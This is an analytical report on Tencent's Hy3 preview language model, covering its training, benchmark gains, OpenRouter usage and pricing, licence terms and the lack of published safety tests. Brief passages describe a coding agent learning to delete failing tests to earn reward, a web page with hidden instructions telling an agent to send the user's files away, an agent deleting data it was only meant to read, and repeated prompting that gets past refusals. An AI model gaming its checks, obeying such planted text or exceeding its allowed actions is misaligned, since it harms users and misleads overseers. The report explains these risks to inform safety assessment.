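Hy3 preview has about 27% fewer parameters than Hy2, yet it solved 107 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and answered more than twice as many BrowseComp questions. Tencent credits new training systems and more training on agent tasks. That explanation is plausible, and the July version suggests that further training can greatly improve this network without making it larger. But Tencent changed so much between Hy2 and Hy3 preview that estimating the effect of any one change is mostly guesswork.

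Tencent's models had been getting smaller. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes a model from May 2025 with 560 billion parameters, 56 billion of them active. Hy2, from that December, had 32 billion active parameters, and Hy3 preview had 21 billion. The number of parameters affects how much a network can learn, but how much it does learn also depends on the amount and quality of its training.

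### Tencent's account

Tencent released Hy3 preview at most about twelve weeks after it began rebuilding its pretraining and reinforcement learning systems. That counts from late January 2026, the earlier of the two dates Tencent gives for that work. Tencent does not say when training began.

A rough calculation shows whether that schedule is realistic. The usual estimate for the arithmetic in pretraining is

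operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If Tencent trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this class, training would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An H20, from the GPU family Tencent recommends for running the model, can perform at most about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and might sustain 40% of that in training. Finishing in six weeks would take around 12,000 H20s, or far fewer of a faster chip. A company as large as Tencent could probably manage this, although it would have had little time to recover from a failed run.

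Tencent is less clear about which change mattered most. On the model's download page, it attributes the coding and search results to "a rebuilt RL infrastructure and larger-scale training tasks" (RL is reinforcement learning). In the April announcement, it also credits the new pretraining system. Better pretraining should help with nearly everything, while the benefits of reinforcement learning on agent tasks should be mainly in agent work.

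According to AGI-Signal's *半年重建，腾讯再交卷* (2026), Yao Shunyu said in June that the algorithms behind large models are now fairly trivial and that the real skill is in infrastructure, data and evaluation. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so its account of his remarks may not be exact. But the view fits Hy3 preview, whose network consists almost entirely of standard parts.

### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

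Tencent hasn't published the method it used for Hy3 preview. In general, reinforcement learning on coding and search tasks works like this:

1. The training program gives the model a task and has it make several separate attempts. For coding, each attempt runs in its own container.
2. An automatic check examines each result. It runs hidden tests on a piece of code, or compares the answer to a search question with the correct one.
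3. The program turns the result into a reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The updated model then starts on new tasks.

For developers who want to do this themselves with the July version, Tencent provides a recipe that uses GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. This method compares attempts at the same task. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

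Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. The training program raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts and lowers it for every token in the six failed ones, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities.

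This way of assigning credit is crude, because a successful attempt may include a pointless search that gets the same credit as the step that found the bug. But over thousands of attempts, pointless steps appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects largely cancel out. Useful steps appear more often in successes, so the model gradually learns to take them.

If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

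1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 8% for a task the model solves 1% of the time, 34% at a success rate of 5%, 99% at 50%, and 8% again at 99%. Training therefore needs a large supply of moderately difficult tasks, and these become too easy as the model improves, which is a good reason for Tencent to have built more.

It also makes the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning hard to separate. If a better base model raises the success rate on a set of hard tasks from 1% to 5%, about four times as many groups become useful for reinforcement learning.

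The automatic check must be designed carefully because training reinforces anything that passes it. A coding agent that can edit the tests may learn to delete the ones it fails, and a search agent may learn to guess when a question has only a few possible answers. Questions like those in BrowseComp have too many possible answers for guessing to work, which may be one reason Tencent's search scores rose so much.

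Long tasks also put heavy demands on the training systems. At 20 tokens a second, roughly the speed each user got in vLLM's test of Hy3 preview, an attempt of 5,000 tokens takes about four minutes and one of 100,000 tokens takes about 83 minutes. If the training program waits for the slowest attempt before each update, many GPUs sit idle. Otherwise, some attempts come from an older version of the model, and the update has to account for that.

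One program generates a mixture-of-experts model's attempts at tasks, and another trains the model on them. The two programs may round numbers slightly differently, so when two experts have nearly equal scores, each program may use a different one. Training then adjusts an expert that didn't help produce the text. Better systems can reduce such errors and fit more attempts into the same time, so they could improve the model even with the same tasks and algorithm.

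### What Tencent hasn't disclosed

Tencent's published account of Hy3 preview leaves out most of what an outsider would need to explain the gains:

- how much text it used in pretraining, where the text came from, and how much of it other models wrote
- how much computing power each stage of training took
- how many reinforcement learning tasks it used, how it scored them, and whether it removed any that resembled the benchmarks
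- how Hy2's base model performed
- what happened when it changed one part of the training and kept the rest the same.

The guide Tencent's *Model Training* is for developers who want to train the model further, and covers how to format their own examples.

The lack of controlled comparisons is the most serious gap. Even four models would help: one with the old pretraining and old post-training, one with both new, and two with one of each. Suppose the all-old model scored 53 on SWE-bench Verified, the one with only new pretraining 58, the one with only new post-training 64, and the all-new model 74. New pretraining alone would then add 5 points, new post-training alone would add 11, and the other 5 points of the total gain would appear only with both. Tencent has published scores for the equivalents of the all-old and all-new models, but those models also differ in size. Running all four at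 295 billion parameters would be very expensive, but developers often run comparisons like this on much smaller models.

### The base model

Hy3 preview's base model gives a more direct view of pretraining, because Tencent tested it before any post-training. Most of these tests begin with a few solved examples to show the model what kind of answer should follow. Tencent compares it with the base versions of three other Chinese models on 20 tests, including these:

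| | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-4.5 | Hy3 preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 1,043 | 671 | 355 | 295 |
| Active parameters (billions) | 32 | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| MATH, competition problems (%) | 71.20 | 59.37 | 61.00 | 76.28 |
| GSM8K, school word problems (%) | 93.46 | 88.15 | 90.06 | 95.37 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6, programming (%) | 30.86 | 29.31 | 27.43 | 34.86 |
| MMLU, general exam questions (%) | 88.24 | 87.68 | 87.73 | 87.42 |
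| SimpleQA, short factual questions (%) | 34.37 | 26.15 | 29.26 | 26.47 |

Hy3 preview's base model came first on eight of the 20 tests, including all three in mathematics, and Kimi-K2's came first on ten. Many of the differences are tiny, such as the 0.8 points between first and last place on MMLU. Hy3 preview's lead on MATH and its deficit on SimpleQA are much larger.

Size probably explains some of this pattern. A model has to store each obscure fact separately, and Kimi-K2 has three and a half times as many parameters as Hy3 preview to store them in. But DeepSeek-V3 has more than twice as many as Hy3 preview and did no better on SimpleQA, so the training text must matter too. In mathematics, a method learned from one problem can solve many others, so more good worked solutions in the training text could help even a fairly small model.

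The choice of rivals favours Tencent because they are all older models. DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024, and the other two came out in July 2025, nine months before Hy3 preview. Tencent therefore had more time to learn from other developers and collect better text. The test answers were also more likely to end up in its training data, since the MATH problems have been public since 2021 and the LiveCodeBench-v6 problems since spring 2025 at the latest.

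The larger problem is that the table doesn't include Hy2's base model. The results are good evidence that by early 2026 Tencent could pretrain a base model that was competitive with the best open models of mid-2025 and smaller than them. But Hy2's pretraining may have been just as good, in which case pretraining would explain none of Hy3 preview's gain over Hy2.

### More post-training, same network

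The July version is the closest thing to a controlled experiment that Tencent has published. The size and architecture stayed the same, and DoNews's *腾讯混元Hy3正式上线* (2026) lists three changes to post-training: more computing power, better and more varied data, and training specifically to reduce hallucinations. Tencent released no new base model in July, which suggests that it reused April's.

| Test | Hy3 preview (%) | Hy3, July version (%) | Reduction in failures |
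|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.4 | 78.0 | 14% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 46.0 | 57.9 | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 33% |
| BrowseComp | 67.1 | 84.2 | 52% |
| MathArena Apex | 12.8 | 38.7 | 30% |
| SkillsBench | 29.1 | 55.3 | 37% |

All these scores come from Tencent. They are strong evidence that post-training alone can greatly improve a network of this size, unless Tencent also changed the test set-ups. Such a change would matter most for BrowseComp, where a larger token allowance or better context management could account for part of the 17-point rise. That rise took the July version slightly past Claude Opus 4.6's 83.7%.

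The small gain on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence by itself because it is only 1.3 times its standard error, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent. But if OpenAI is right about the faulty tests, a model can legitimately score only about 84%, so there was little room to improve. SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks and more room to improve, and the gain there was almost 12 points, which is over four times the standard error for its public set of 731 tasks.

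The gain on MathArena Apex should be interpreted more cautiously. The benchmark consists of competition problems chosen because leading models failed them, and the original set had only 12. At that size, the standard error of the July score would be about 14 points, and the tripling of the score could depend on just a few problems.

Tencent also reports large improvements on long conversations. According to AGI-Signal, the model's score rose from 42.9% to 75.1% on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find the right earlier passage among several similar ones. The attention design hadn't changed, so much of the preview's weakness with long conversations probably came from its training.

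In Tencent's internal tests of office work, the share of tasks completed rose from 72% to 90%, and the average time fell by 34%. These tests are closer to what customers want than most benchmarks, but Tencent had used feedback from the same products to decide what to fix, so some of the gain may be specific to the requests and tools in those products. Such a gain is still valuable to a company training a model mainly for its own products, but outsiders can learn less from it about how much the model improved in general.

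### The test by 270 experts

In Tencent's blind test, the July version scored 2.67 out of 4 and GLM-5.1 scored 2.51. The July version's lead was largest in building user interfaces for websites and applications, in data storage, and in automated software testing and release. AGI-Signal describes the experts as internal, so they were presumably Tencent employees.

The test was blind, so the experts could not deliberately favour their employer's model unless they recognised its style. The choice of tasks could still have favoured it, since Tencent had been improving the model for similar work.

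The 0.16-point lead could be real or due to chance, depending on the number of tasks and the spread of the ratings, which Tencent didn't report. Suppose the difference between the two models' ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point from task to task. With 270 tasks, one per expert, the standard error of the lead would be 1/√270, or 0.06 points, and the lead would probably be real. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be 0.10 points, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

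A later test shows how small such a lead can be. For Hy4 preview, Tencent had 163 internal experts rate results on 203 engineering tasks and published the wins and losses. Hy4 preview averaged 2.99 against 2.92 for GLM-5.3, winning 46.8% of the comparisons, tying 12.8% and losing 40.4%. Two equally good models could easily produce that split, about 95 wins to 82, by chance.

The July test does little to explain the gains, because its published result compares Hy3 with GLM-5.1, not with Hy3 preview or Hy2. It supports Tencent's claim that the finished model was useful for real work, but it doesn't measure how much more useful the extra post-training made the model.

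### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis tested both versions, and four of its tests allow a fairly direct comparison. The July scores come from its *GLM-5.3 (max) 与 Hy3 对比*.

| Test | Hy3 preview (%) | Hy3, July version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR v1.1, long documents | 64.7 | 79 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 41.2 | 49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 33 |
| CritPt, research physics | 4.6 | 5 |

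Three of the four scores rose clearly. The improvement on long documents fits Tencent's MRCR result, although AA-LCR has only about 100 questions. CritPt hardly changed, so the additional post-training seems to have done little for research-level physics, despite the much higher score on MathArena Apex.

The preview's overall Intelligence Index score of 41.9 can't be compared directly with the 41 that Artificial Analysis' *Hy3 vs. GPT-5 (high)* gives for the July version, because the scores come from different editions of the index. Even a fair comparison would have limits, since a difference in scores can't identify the design choice behind it, as noted by Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language model designs.

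These outside results confirm a general improvement but not the large gains Tencent reports for agents, because Artificial Analysis's agent tests changed too much between the two releases for a direct comparison. The tests do show that, even after post-training, Hy3 was still weak on harder agent tasks in July. It solved 1% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which are much harder than those in version 2.1, while GLM-5.3 solved 42%.

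DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which is almost the same size as Hy3 preview, offers better outside evidence that post-training alone can greatly improve a model. Gartner's *First Takes* reports that DeepSeek redid the model's post-training and kept the architecture and size exactly the same. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the new version scored 50 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an outside company, compared with 40 for the April preview and 44 for the larger V4 Pro.

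### How much of this applies to Hy2

None of this evidence directly measures the step from Hy2 to Hy3 preview, when Tencent changed the pretraining, the post-training and the network. But the July results suggest which gains post-training could have produced.

On BrowseComp, the failure rate fell by 54% between Hy2 and the preview, and by another 52% between the preview and the July version. If the test set-up didn't change, the second fall suggests that post-training can cut failures by about half, so it could also account for most of the first gain. The Terminal-Bench results are similar, with failures down 41% and then 33%, though the versions of the test differed slightly.

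On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, failures fell by 46% in the first step but only 14% in the second. The faulty tests may explain the slowdown, or the easy improvements from post-training may have run out. Better pretraining may also have produced much of the first gain, with no similar improvement in July. The base model's strong LiveCodeBench score fits that explanation but can't confirm it without a score for Hy2's base model.

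## Price, running costs and the surge in use on OpenRouter

Hy3 preview was cheap from the start. Few developers had heard of it, but for part of May 2026 it was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. The low price explains some of that use, but DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost less in practice, and the public figures don't show who was using Tencent's model.

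### What Tencent charged

At launch, Tencent's cloud service charged about $0.18 per million input tokens, $0.06 per million cached input tokens and $0.59 per million output tokens. The input and output prices are "starting at" prices, and the announcement doesn't say what would raise them. Tencent also sold monthly plans for individuals, from around $4.10.

The cached price matters most for an agent. The model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step. The provider can reuse the KV cache from the previous step and passes on part of the saving as a discount.

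Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The total input is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new; the other 96% repeat earlier text. If the model writes 400 tokens at each step, the whole run costs about 47 cents at Tencent's launch prices without caching, or about 18 cents if all the repeated text comes from the cache. Output accounts for little more than one cent of either total.

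### Tencent's efficiency claims

Tencent's announcement also has several figures for speed and reliability, mostly without a clear baseline:

| Claim | Compared with | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| 40% better inference efficiency | Nothing named | Whether this means tokens per GPU, cost or something else |
| 54% less time to the first token in CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy | An unnamed earlier set-up | Prompt length, reasoning setting, number of users |
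| 47% less time for the full response in the same products | An unnamed earlier set-up | Length of the responses |
| Success rate above 99.99% in the same products | Nothing named | What counts as a success |
| Agent workflows of up to 495 steps | Nothing, since this is a maximum | Typical length, and how many long workflows finished |

The two time savings are probably relative to Hy2, which Tencent names as the baseline for a separate claim about slides, but the products may have been using another model. A 40% rise in speed would cut response time by only 29%, so something else, such as shorter answers, probably contributed to the 47% cut. If the old set-up reasoned before answering and the new one didn't, that alone could account for the saving.

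The success rate is probably the share of requests that returned a response without a technical error. It can't be the share of tasks completed, because the earlier completion rate was 72% in Tencent's own office tests in July. Technical errors still matter in long workflows. At a 99.99% success rate per request, an agent making 495 requests would have about a 95% chance of avoiding them all.

A 495-step workflow must also fit into the context window. If the agent never discarded or summarised anything, each step could add only about 530 tokens. Such a run would send about 65 million input tokens, nearly all of them resent from earlier steps, and would cost about $4 with perfect caching or $12 with none.

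### From free to first place

Tencent offered Hy3 preview on OpenRouter free for two weeks. Usage rose quickly. Tencent's *腾讯Hy在X:发布两周后,Hy3预览版成为OpenRouter周排行榜第一名* (2026), a post of 6 May, gives 3.66 trillion tokens in a week, almost four times the previous week's total. It names Hermes Agent, Claude Code, Kilo Code, OpenClaw and Cline as the top apps using the model. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, but users can connect it to other companies' models.)

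The free period ended on 8 May. According to KrASIA's *Tencent’s AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the model had ranked first on OpenRouter since 28 April and stayed there after developers had to pay. Tencent included the ranking in its quarterly results. ciw.news' *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent’s AI architecture starts to deliver* (2026) reports cumulative use from 23 April to 12 May of 7.7 trillion tokens for Hy3 preview, 5.0 trillion for Kimi K2.6 and 4.0 trillion for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

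On 25 May, Hy3 preview and V4 Flash each led the highest-ranked Claude model by more than 50%. The reporter 宋欣悦 (Song Xinyue) compiles weekly totals from OpenRouter's data for a Chinese business newspaper. The June figures below come from 宋's 2026 articles *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1* and *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*, with some weeks calculated from the percentage changes.

| Week | Hy3 preview (trillion tokens) | Share of OpenRouter's total | Rank |
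|---|---|---|---|
| To 6 May, free | 3.66 | 15.4% | 1 |
| To about 23 May, paid | 3.38 | | 1 or 2 |
| 25–31 May | 3.0 | 10% | 2 |
| 1–7 June | 2.9 | 8% | 2 |
| 8–14 June | 4.1 | 9% | 3 |
| 15–21 June | 3.6 | 8% | 4 |

Usage held fairly steady while the rest of OpenRouter grew, so the model's share fell by about half.

The 210% weekly rise reported for Hy3 preview in a headline of 18 May is misleading, because most of it was probably an effect of how OpenRouter counts use. The headline, which also put the model in first place, came ten days after the free offer ended. OpenRouter ranks the free and paid variants of a model separately, and the paid variant had existed for only three days of the previous week. Going from three days to seven would produce a rise of 133% with no change in daily traffic.

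### The effective price

After the free period, OpenRouter listed Hy3 preview at $0.066 per million input tokens and $0.26 per million output tokens, less than half what Tencent charged on its own cloud. The only provider on OpenRouter, Singapore-based SiliconFlow, charged $0.029 per million cached input tokens and ran the model with 8-bit weights.

Let p be the normal input price, c the cached price and h the share of input that comes from the cache. The average price of input is then

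average = h × c + (1 − h) × p

In late May, OpenRouter reported an average of $0.034 for Hy3 preview. Solving for h gives

h = (0.066 − 0.034) / (0.066 − 0.029) ≈ 0.86

So about 86% of the input came from the cache. Later data confirm that the formula matches OpenRouter's method. In November, OpenRouter listed an input price of $0.18, a cached price of $0.06 and a cached share of 44.2%. The formula gives an average of $0.127, the same as the one on the page.

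The 86% is also plausible for agent work. The coding agent OpenCode publishes usage data showing a cached share of 77% for the paid Hy3 preview and 90% for the free variant (*tencent/hy3-preview:free*). The average session used 980,000 tokens on the paid variant and 1.5 million on the free one.

OpenRouter's headline price for DeepSeek V4 Flash was $0.10, about 50% higher than Hy3 preview's. But 13 providers offered V4 Flash, at different prices. DeepSeek's own service charged only 2% of its normal input price for cached text, and its average price was $0.018. Hy3 preview therefore cost nearly twice as much in use, despite its lower list price.

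DeepSeek's cached price was $0.0028, which at 2% implies that its own normal price was $0.14 rather than the headline $0.10. On those figures, the comparison depends heavily on caching:

| Share of input from the cache | Hy3 preview at SiliconFlow | V4 Flash at DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.066 | $0.140 |
| 50% | $0.048 | $0.071 |
| 74% | $0.039 | $0.038 |
| 86% | $0.034 | $0.022 |
| 95% | $0.031 | $0.010 |

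Hy3 preview was cheaper than V4 Flash for separate short questions, but V4 Flash from DeepSeek was cheaper for long agent sessions. Other V4 Flash providers charged 20% to 50% of the normal input price for cached input. At a normal price of $0.10 and with 86% of input cached, their average input price would be $0.031 to $0.057, so Hy3 preview was competitive with V4 Flash from any provider except DeepSeek.

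SiliconFlow probably made little money at its prices. At the speeds in vLLM's example test, a server with eight GPUs would process about 16.8 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens an hour. SiliconFlow would earn $1.66 for that, or 21 cents per GPU, which is probably less than the server costs. The test ran only 32 requests at a time and the calculation leaves out caching, so a busy provider could earn several times more, but SiliconFlow may still have subsidised the price.

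### Who was using it?

The best-known attempt to explain the ranking is a post of 26 May by the data scientist Max Woolf, which Willison (2026) linked to when the July version came out. Woolf had never heard of the model and found almost no discussion of it. About 98% of the tokens were input, paid use had been steady since 8 May, and the five biggest apps on the model's page accounted for less than 1% of its activity. Woolf guessed that one large application with no connection to Tencent was using Hy3 preview to process data, and not only for coding.

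The free fortnight is a good explanation for the initial surge. The July version supports this, since it was also free at first and went straight to first place, with 6.13 trillion tokens in its first week, according to *连续七周增长！中国大模型周调用量达27.58万亿Token，是美国的四倍以上* (宋, 2026). But free use can't account for the ranking in late May, because weekly traffic two weeks after the offer ended was only about 8% below its 6 May level. At most, the offer brought in developers who then stayed, which is believable at three or four cents per million tokens.

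A low price must have helped too. 宋 reports that American companies had sent over 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Price alone doesn't explain why they would choose Hy3 preview over V4 Flash. Some may not have been able to use DeepSeek's own service, which reserved the right to train on customers' text, and others may have compared only list prices. In early June OpenRouter listed a further price cut, to $0.063 for input and $0.21 for output. Use of Hy3 preview rose by about 40% in the week of 8–14 June, but the gain didn't last, and total OpenRouter traffic rose by 24% in the same week.

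Quality is a weaker explanation for the surge. In Woolf's informal tests, the model performed on par with other Chinese models and well behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which fits the benchmark results. The model was good enough for many jobs at its price, but several rivals were too.

The listed apps account for only a tiny share of the traffic, which is consistent with Woolf's guess of a single large customer. But the list doesn't settle the question, because it covers only public apps. Requests from software that doesn't identify itself could come from one company or from thousands of separate programs. Such a list can miss apps like OpenCode, whose data show 623 billion tokens on the paid model over two months, or roughly 70 billion a week. If those went through OpenRouter, they were about 2% of the model's traffic, more than the five listed apps combined.

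The type of work is also uncertain. The high share of cached input suggests agents, but a program that sent the same 6,000 tokens of instructions with every 1,000-token document would also have 86% of its input cached. Bulk data processing of this kind is slightly less likely because it usually needs answers in a fixed format that other software can read, and SiliconFlow's service had no setting to enforce one. A developer could still ask for the format in the prompt and reject bad answers.

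Tencent's restrictive licence may well explain why the preview had only one provider, which would otherwise look suspicious. ModelIndex.ai's *Hy3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists six providers for the July version, which has a permissive licence.

Could the traffic have been artificial? Woolf thought it would be very expensive to fake, but the effective price suggests otherwise. With 98% input, 3.38 trillion tokens would have cost about

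3.31 million × $0.034 + 0.07 million × $0.26 ≈ $130,000

a week, where the quantities are in millions of tokens. Over a quarter that is about a thousandth of the 11.3 billion yuan that Tencent spent on selling and marketing in early 2026. So cost doesn't rule it out, but there is no evidence that it happened. Nor is Tencent's own product traffic a likely source, because the company can run the model on its own servers.

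OpenRouter hasn't settled the question. In an online discussion of Woolf's post, one of its founders said that a very large app is often behind a surge, and that such an app nearly always has many users of its own. The founder was speaking generally, not about Hy3 preview, and agreed that OpenRouter should publish some indication of how many customers a model has. Most likely, the free offer attracted one or a few heavy users who stayed because the model was cheap and worked well enough, but nobody outside OpenRouter and SiliconFlow can check this.

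The traffic has since almost disappeared. SiliconFlow marked the model as deprecated, and by autumn the only provider on OpenRouter was GMICloud, at nearly three times the earlier input price. The five biggest apps then listed by OpenRouter had used about 3.2 billion tokens in total, including 1.86 billion by Hermes Agent. Tencent's newer prices are closer to DeepSeek's approach. *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%，是美国的11.9倍* (宋, 2026) gives Hy4 flash's price as 0.5 yuan per million input tokens, or 0.02 yuan if cached. Cached input therefore costs 4% of the regular input price, compared with 33% for Hy3 preview at Tencent and 44% at SiliconFlow. Hy4 flash was second on OpenRouter in late November, with 26.6 trillion tokens in a week.

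### What a ranking by tokens measures

OpenRouter adds up the input and output tokens that pass through its service, including cached input. It states that none of its usage charts "measures users or spend". The totals leave out everyone who buys directly from Anthropic, Tencent or another company, though news reports sometimes call them global usage.

Token counts give agents much more weight than people asking single questions. The 50-step run above uses 2.57 million tokens, as many as 2,570 people each asking a question that takes 1,000 tokens with its answer. About 1.3 million such runs would reach Hy3 preview's total for a week in May. That could be 130,000 developers with ten runs each, or one company with 190,000 runs a day. The total therefore doesn't show how many developers use the model, although ciw.news calls token usage "a direct proxy for developer adoption".

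A better model can even use fewer tokens, since one that fixes a bug in 40 steps adds less to the total than one that needs 80. A failed attempt also counts as much as a successful one. Models split text into tokens differently, so the same document can add more tokens with one model than with another.

Ranking the models by revenue would give yet another order. Hy3 preview averaged about four cents per million tokens overall, so it brought in less than a model with two thirds of its traffic and an average price of six cents. Anthropic charges far more, so Claude almost certainly earned more on OpenRouter in May despite ranking lower.

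Tencent's standing on OpenRouter depends on whether use is measured in tokens or requests. In the week beginning 2 November, Tencent's Hy4 ranked third by tokens, and the French company Mistral had no model in the top ten. But the two companies each received 2.3% of all requests that week, according to OpenRouter's chart.

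## The licence and the evidence on safety

Tencent released Hy3 preview under its own licence, the Tencent Hy Community License Agreement, which Artificial Analysis summarises as allowing commercial use with restrictions. For the July version, Tencent switched to Apache 2.0, a standard licence with very few conditions. Much less evidence has been published on the model's safety than on its ability. Tencent's page for Hy3 preview gives dozens of benchmark scores but no results on dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse or safe behaviour as an agent.

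### What the community licence restricts

Tencent uses much the same agreement for many of its models. The terms below come from the version for Hunyuan Image 3.0, an image generator (Tencent, 2025). A Hugging Face user's angry post, *You open-sourced my ass*, quotes the main clauses of another version, which uses the newer "Hy" name and covered a translation model called Hy-MT2. Those clauses closely match the 2025 version. Hy3 preview's agreement may differ in detail, so a company that wants to rely on it should check the licence file that comes with the weights.

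The 2025 licence excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and the restriction also applies to the model's output. On a literal reading, a host in Singapore could legally run the model, but a customer in Berlin couldn't use its output. Hy3 preview had geographic limits too. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that the July release removed them, and users on Tencent's page for that version thanked the company for lifting the EU block.

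Most companies pay nothing, but any company whose products together had more than 100 million monthly users needs Tencent's permission, which Tencent may refuse. The 2025 licence counts users in the month before the model's release, so a start-up that reached 200 million users a year later wouldn't need permission for that model, though it might for the next one. The Hugging Face post seems to misread this when it argues that companies lose their rights as soon as they succeed.

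Tencent also forbids using the model or its output to improve any AI model except Tencent's own and their derivatives. A company could fine-tune the model for its customers, but couldn't use it to grade another company's model during reinforcement learning. Tencent does seem to allow distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, because it counts the imitating model as a derivative. The new model then falls under Tencent's terms as well.

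The acceptable use policy lists 20 prohibited uses, including writing malware, exploiting children and promoting terrorism. Some of the prohibitions would affect ordinary businesses. Users may not publish machine-generated text without clearly labelling it, or let the model make high-stakes automated decisions about people's credit, jobs, housing or medical care. Tencent also bans military use and any attempt to get around its safeguards.

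### What changed for a host in July

| | Community licence (2025 version) | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of host and customers | Not the EU, UK or South Korea | Anywhere |
| Companies with over 100 million monthly users at release | Need Tencent's permission | No limit |
| Using output to train other models | Only Tencent's models and derivatives | Allowed |
| Purpose | 20 prohibited uses, which the host must also impose on its customers | No restrictions in the licence |
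| Other people's legal claims over the host's use | Host must defend and compensate Tencent | No such duty, unless the host offers a warranty of its own |
| Disputes with Tencent | Hong Kong law and courts | No court named |

The first and fifth rows probably matter most to a hosting company. A host that sells access online has customers in many countries and can't easily control where they use the output. It would also have to cover Tencent's legal costs if, say, an author sued both companies over something the model wrote.

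Users can also lose their licence by suing Tencent. For example, a newspaper that used the model would lose its licence on the day it sued Tencent for copyright infringement over training on its articles. The equivalent rule in Apache 2.0 applies only to patent suits and ends only the patent rights that come with the licence.

As a result of the July change, more providers offered the July version than the preview. In August, Tencent was also working with Cafe24, a local e-commerce company, to offer the model in South Korea, one of the three places that the 2025 licence excludes.

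The preview apparently stayed under the old terms, since Artificial Analysis still listed it under the community licence after the July release. Companies have little reason to choose the preview over the July version, which has the same architecture, better scores and a freer licence.

The switch to Apache 2.0 also removed the contractual bans on malware and military use. This is probably a small loss for safety, because writing ransomware is already a crime in most countries and a contract under Hong Kong law is unlikely to deter anyone willing to do it. The bans had more effect on companies whose lawyers check licence terms, such as an arms manufacturer or a bank that wanted to automate its lending.

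### Open weights and open source

Tencent described both releases as open source, but the preview doesn't meet the usual standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, doesn't accept licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of use, which rules out both territorial exclusions and a ban on military use. According to the Hugging Face post, Tencent met the initiative's criteria and failed only the stricter ones of the free software movement, but making the files available isn't enough to meet either set of criteria.

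The July version has an open-source licence, but whether the model as a whole is open source depends on what else the developer must publish. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan*, an entry for a smaller Tencent model from 2025, treats training data and weights as separate items for both the base model and the finished one. By that breakdown, Hy3 preview's weights are open for both, but Tencent hasn't published the training data for either.

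The missing training data also matters for safety, because researchers can't search it for working attack code or detailed laboratory methods for handling dangerous viruses. They can only prompt the model and try to infer what it learned.

### What Tencent published about safety

Tencent's page for Hy3 preview and the README in a copy of the code repository both cover the model's abilities, how to run it, train it further and compress it, and which licence applies. Tencent comes closest to discussing the safety of agents when it says the model did well on two agent tests, ClawEval and WildClawBench, but it presents those results as evidence of practical ability. Its figures on hallucination are about reliability, which is only one part of safety.

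Tencent may well have done more testing than it published, since China requires security assessments for many public chatbots and Tencent put Hy3 preview into Yuanbao at launch. But unpublished results can't help an outside developer decide how far to trust a downloaded copy. Artificial Analysis's scores don't help either, because all seven tests on its page for the model measure ability rather than safety.

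Tencent has been much more explicit about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Tencent Cloud's *AI Service Terms* (2026), updated the day before the launch, require customers to accept "full responsibility for all consequences" of their use. The terms also cover software that Tencent licenses for private deployment. The 2025 community licence similarly offers the model without warranty and makes users solely responsible for its output, so users have good reason to want test results.

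Useful safety testing would answer at least three questions. One is whether the model can do anything seriously dangerous. Testers might compare how far novices get in planning to produce a pathogen with and without the model's help, or have the model try to break into a practice network. The published scores give only hints. An 87.8 on a school biology olympiad suggests good textbook knowledge, but guiding someone through laboratory work requires much more. Terminal-Bench includes some security tasks, but Tencent reports only an overall score.

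Another is how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. A high refusal rate can be misleading if the user is free to try again. Suppose the model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one answer in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker can also improve the wording each time. A hosted service can detect 100 similar requests and close the account, whereas nobody monitors a model running on the attacker's own hardware.

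The third question is how the model behaves when it has tools. A search agent may open a web page containing hidden instructions to send the user's files to a stranger, and a coding agent may delete something it was only supposed to read. Even rare errors matter in long tasks. If each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful action, a 495-step workflow would have about a 39% chance of at least one.

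Tencent's published results don't include a figure for Hy3 preview. There is no reason to think it is one in a thousand, and it could be far lower.

### Why a download is different

When a company finds a serious fault in a model it hosts, it can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off. Doubleword, for example, stopped serving its copy of the July version on 30 October 2026, but this did not affect copies elsewhere.

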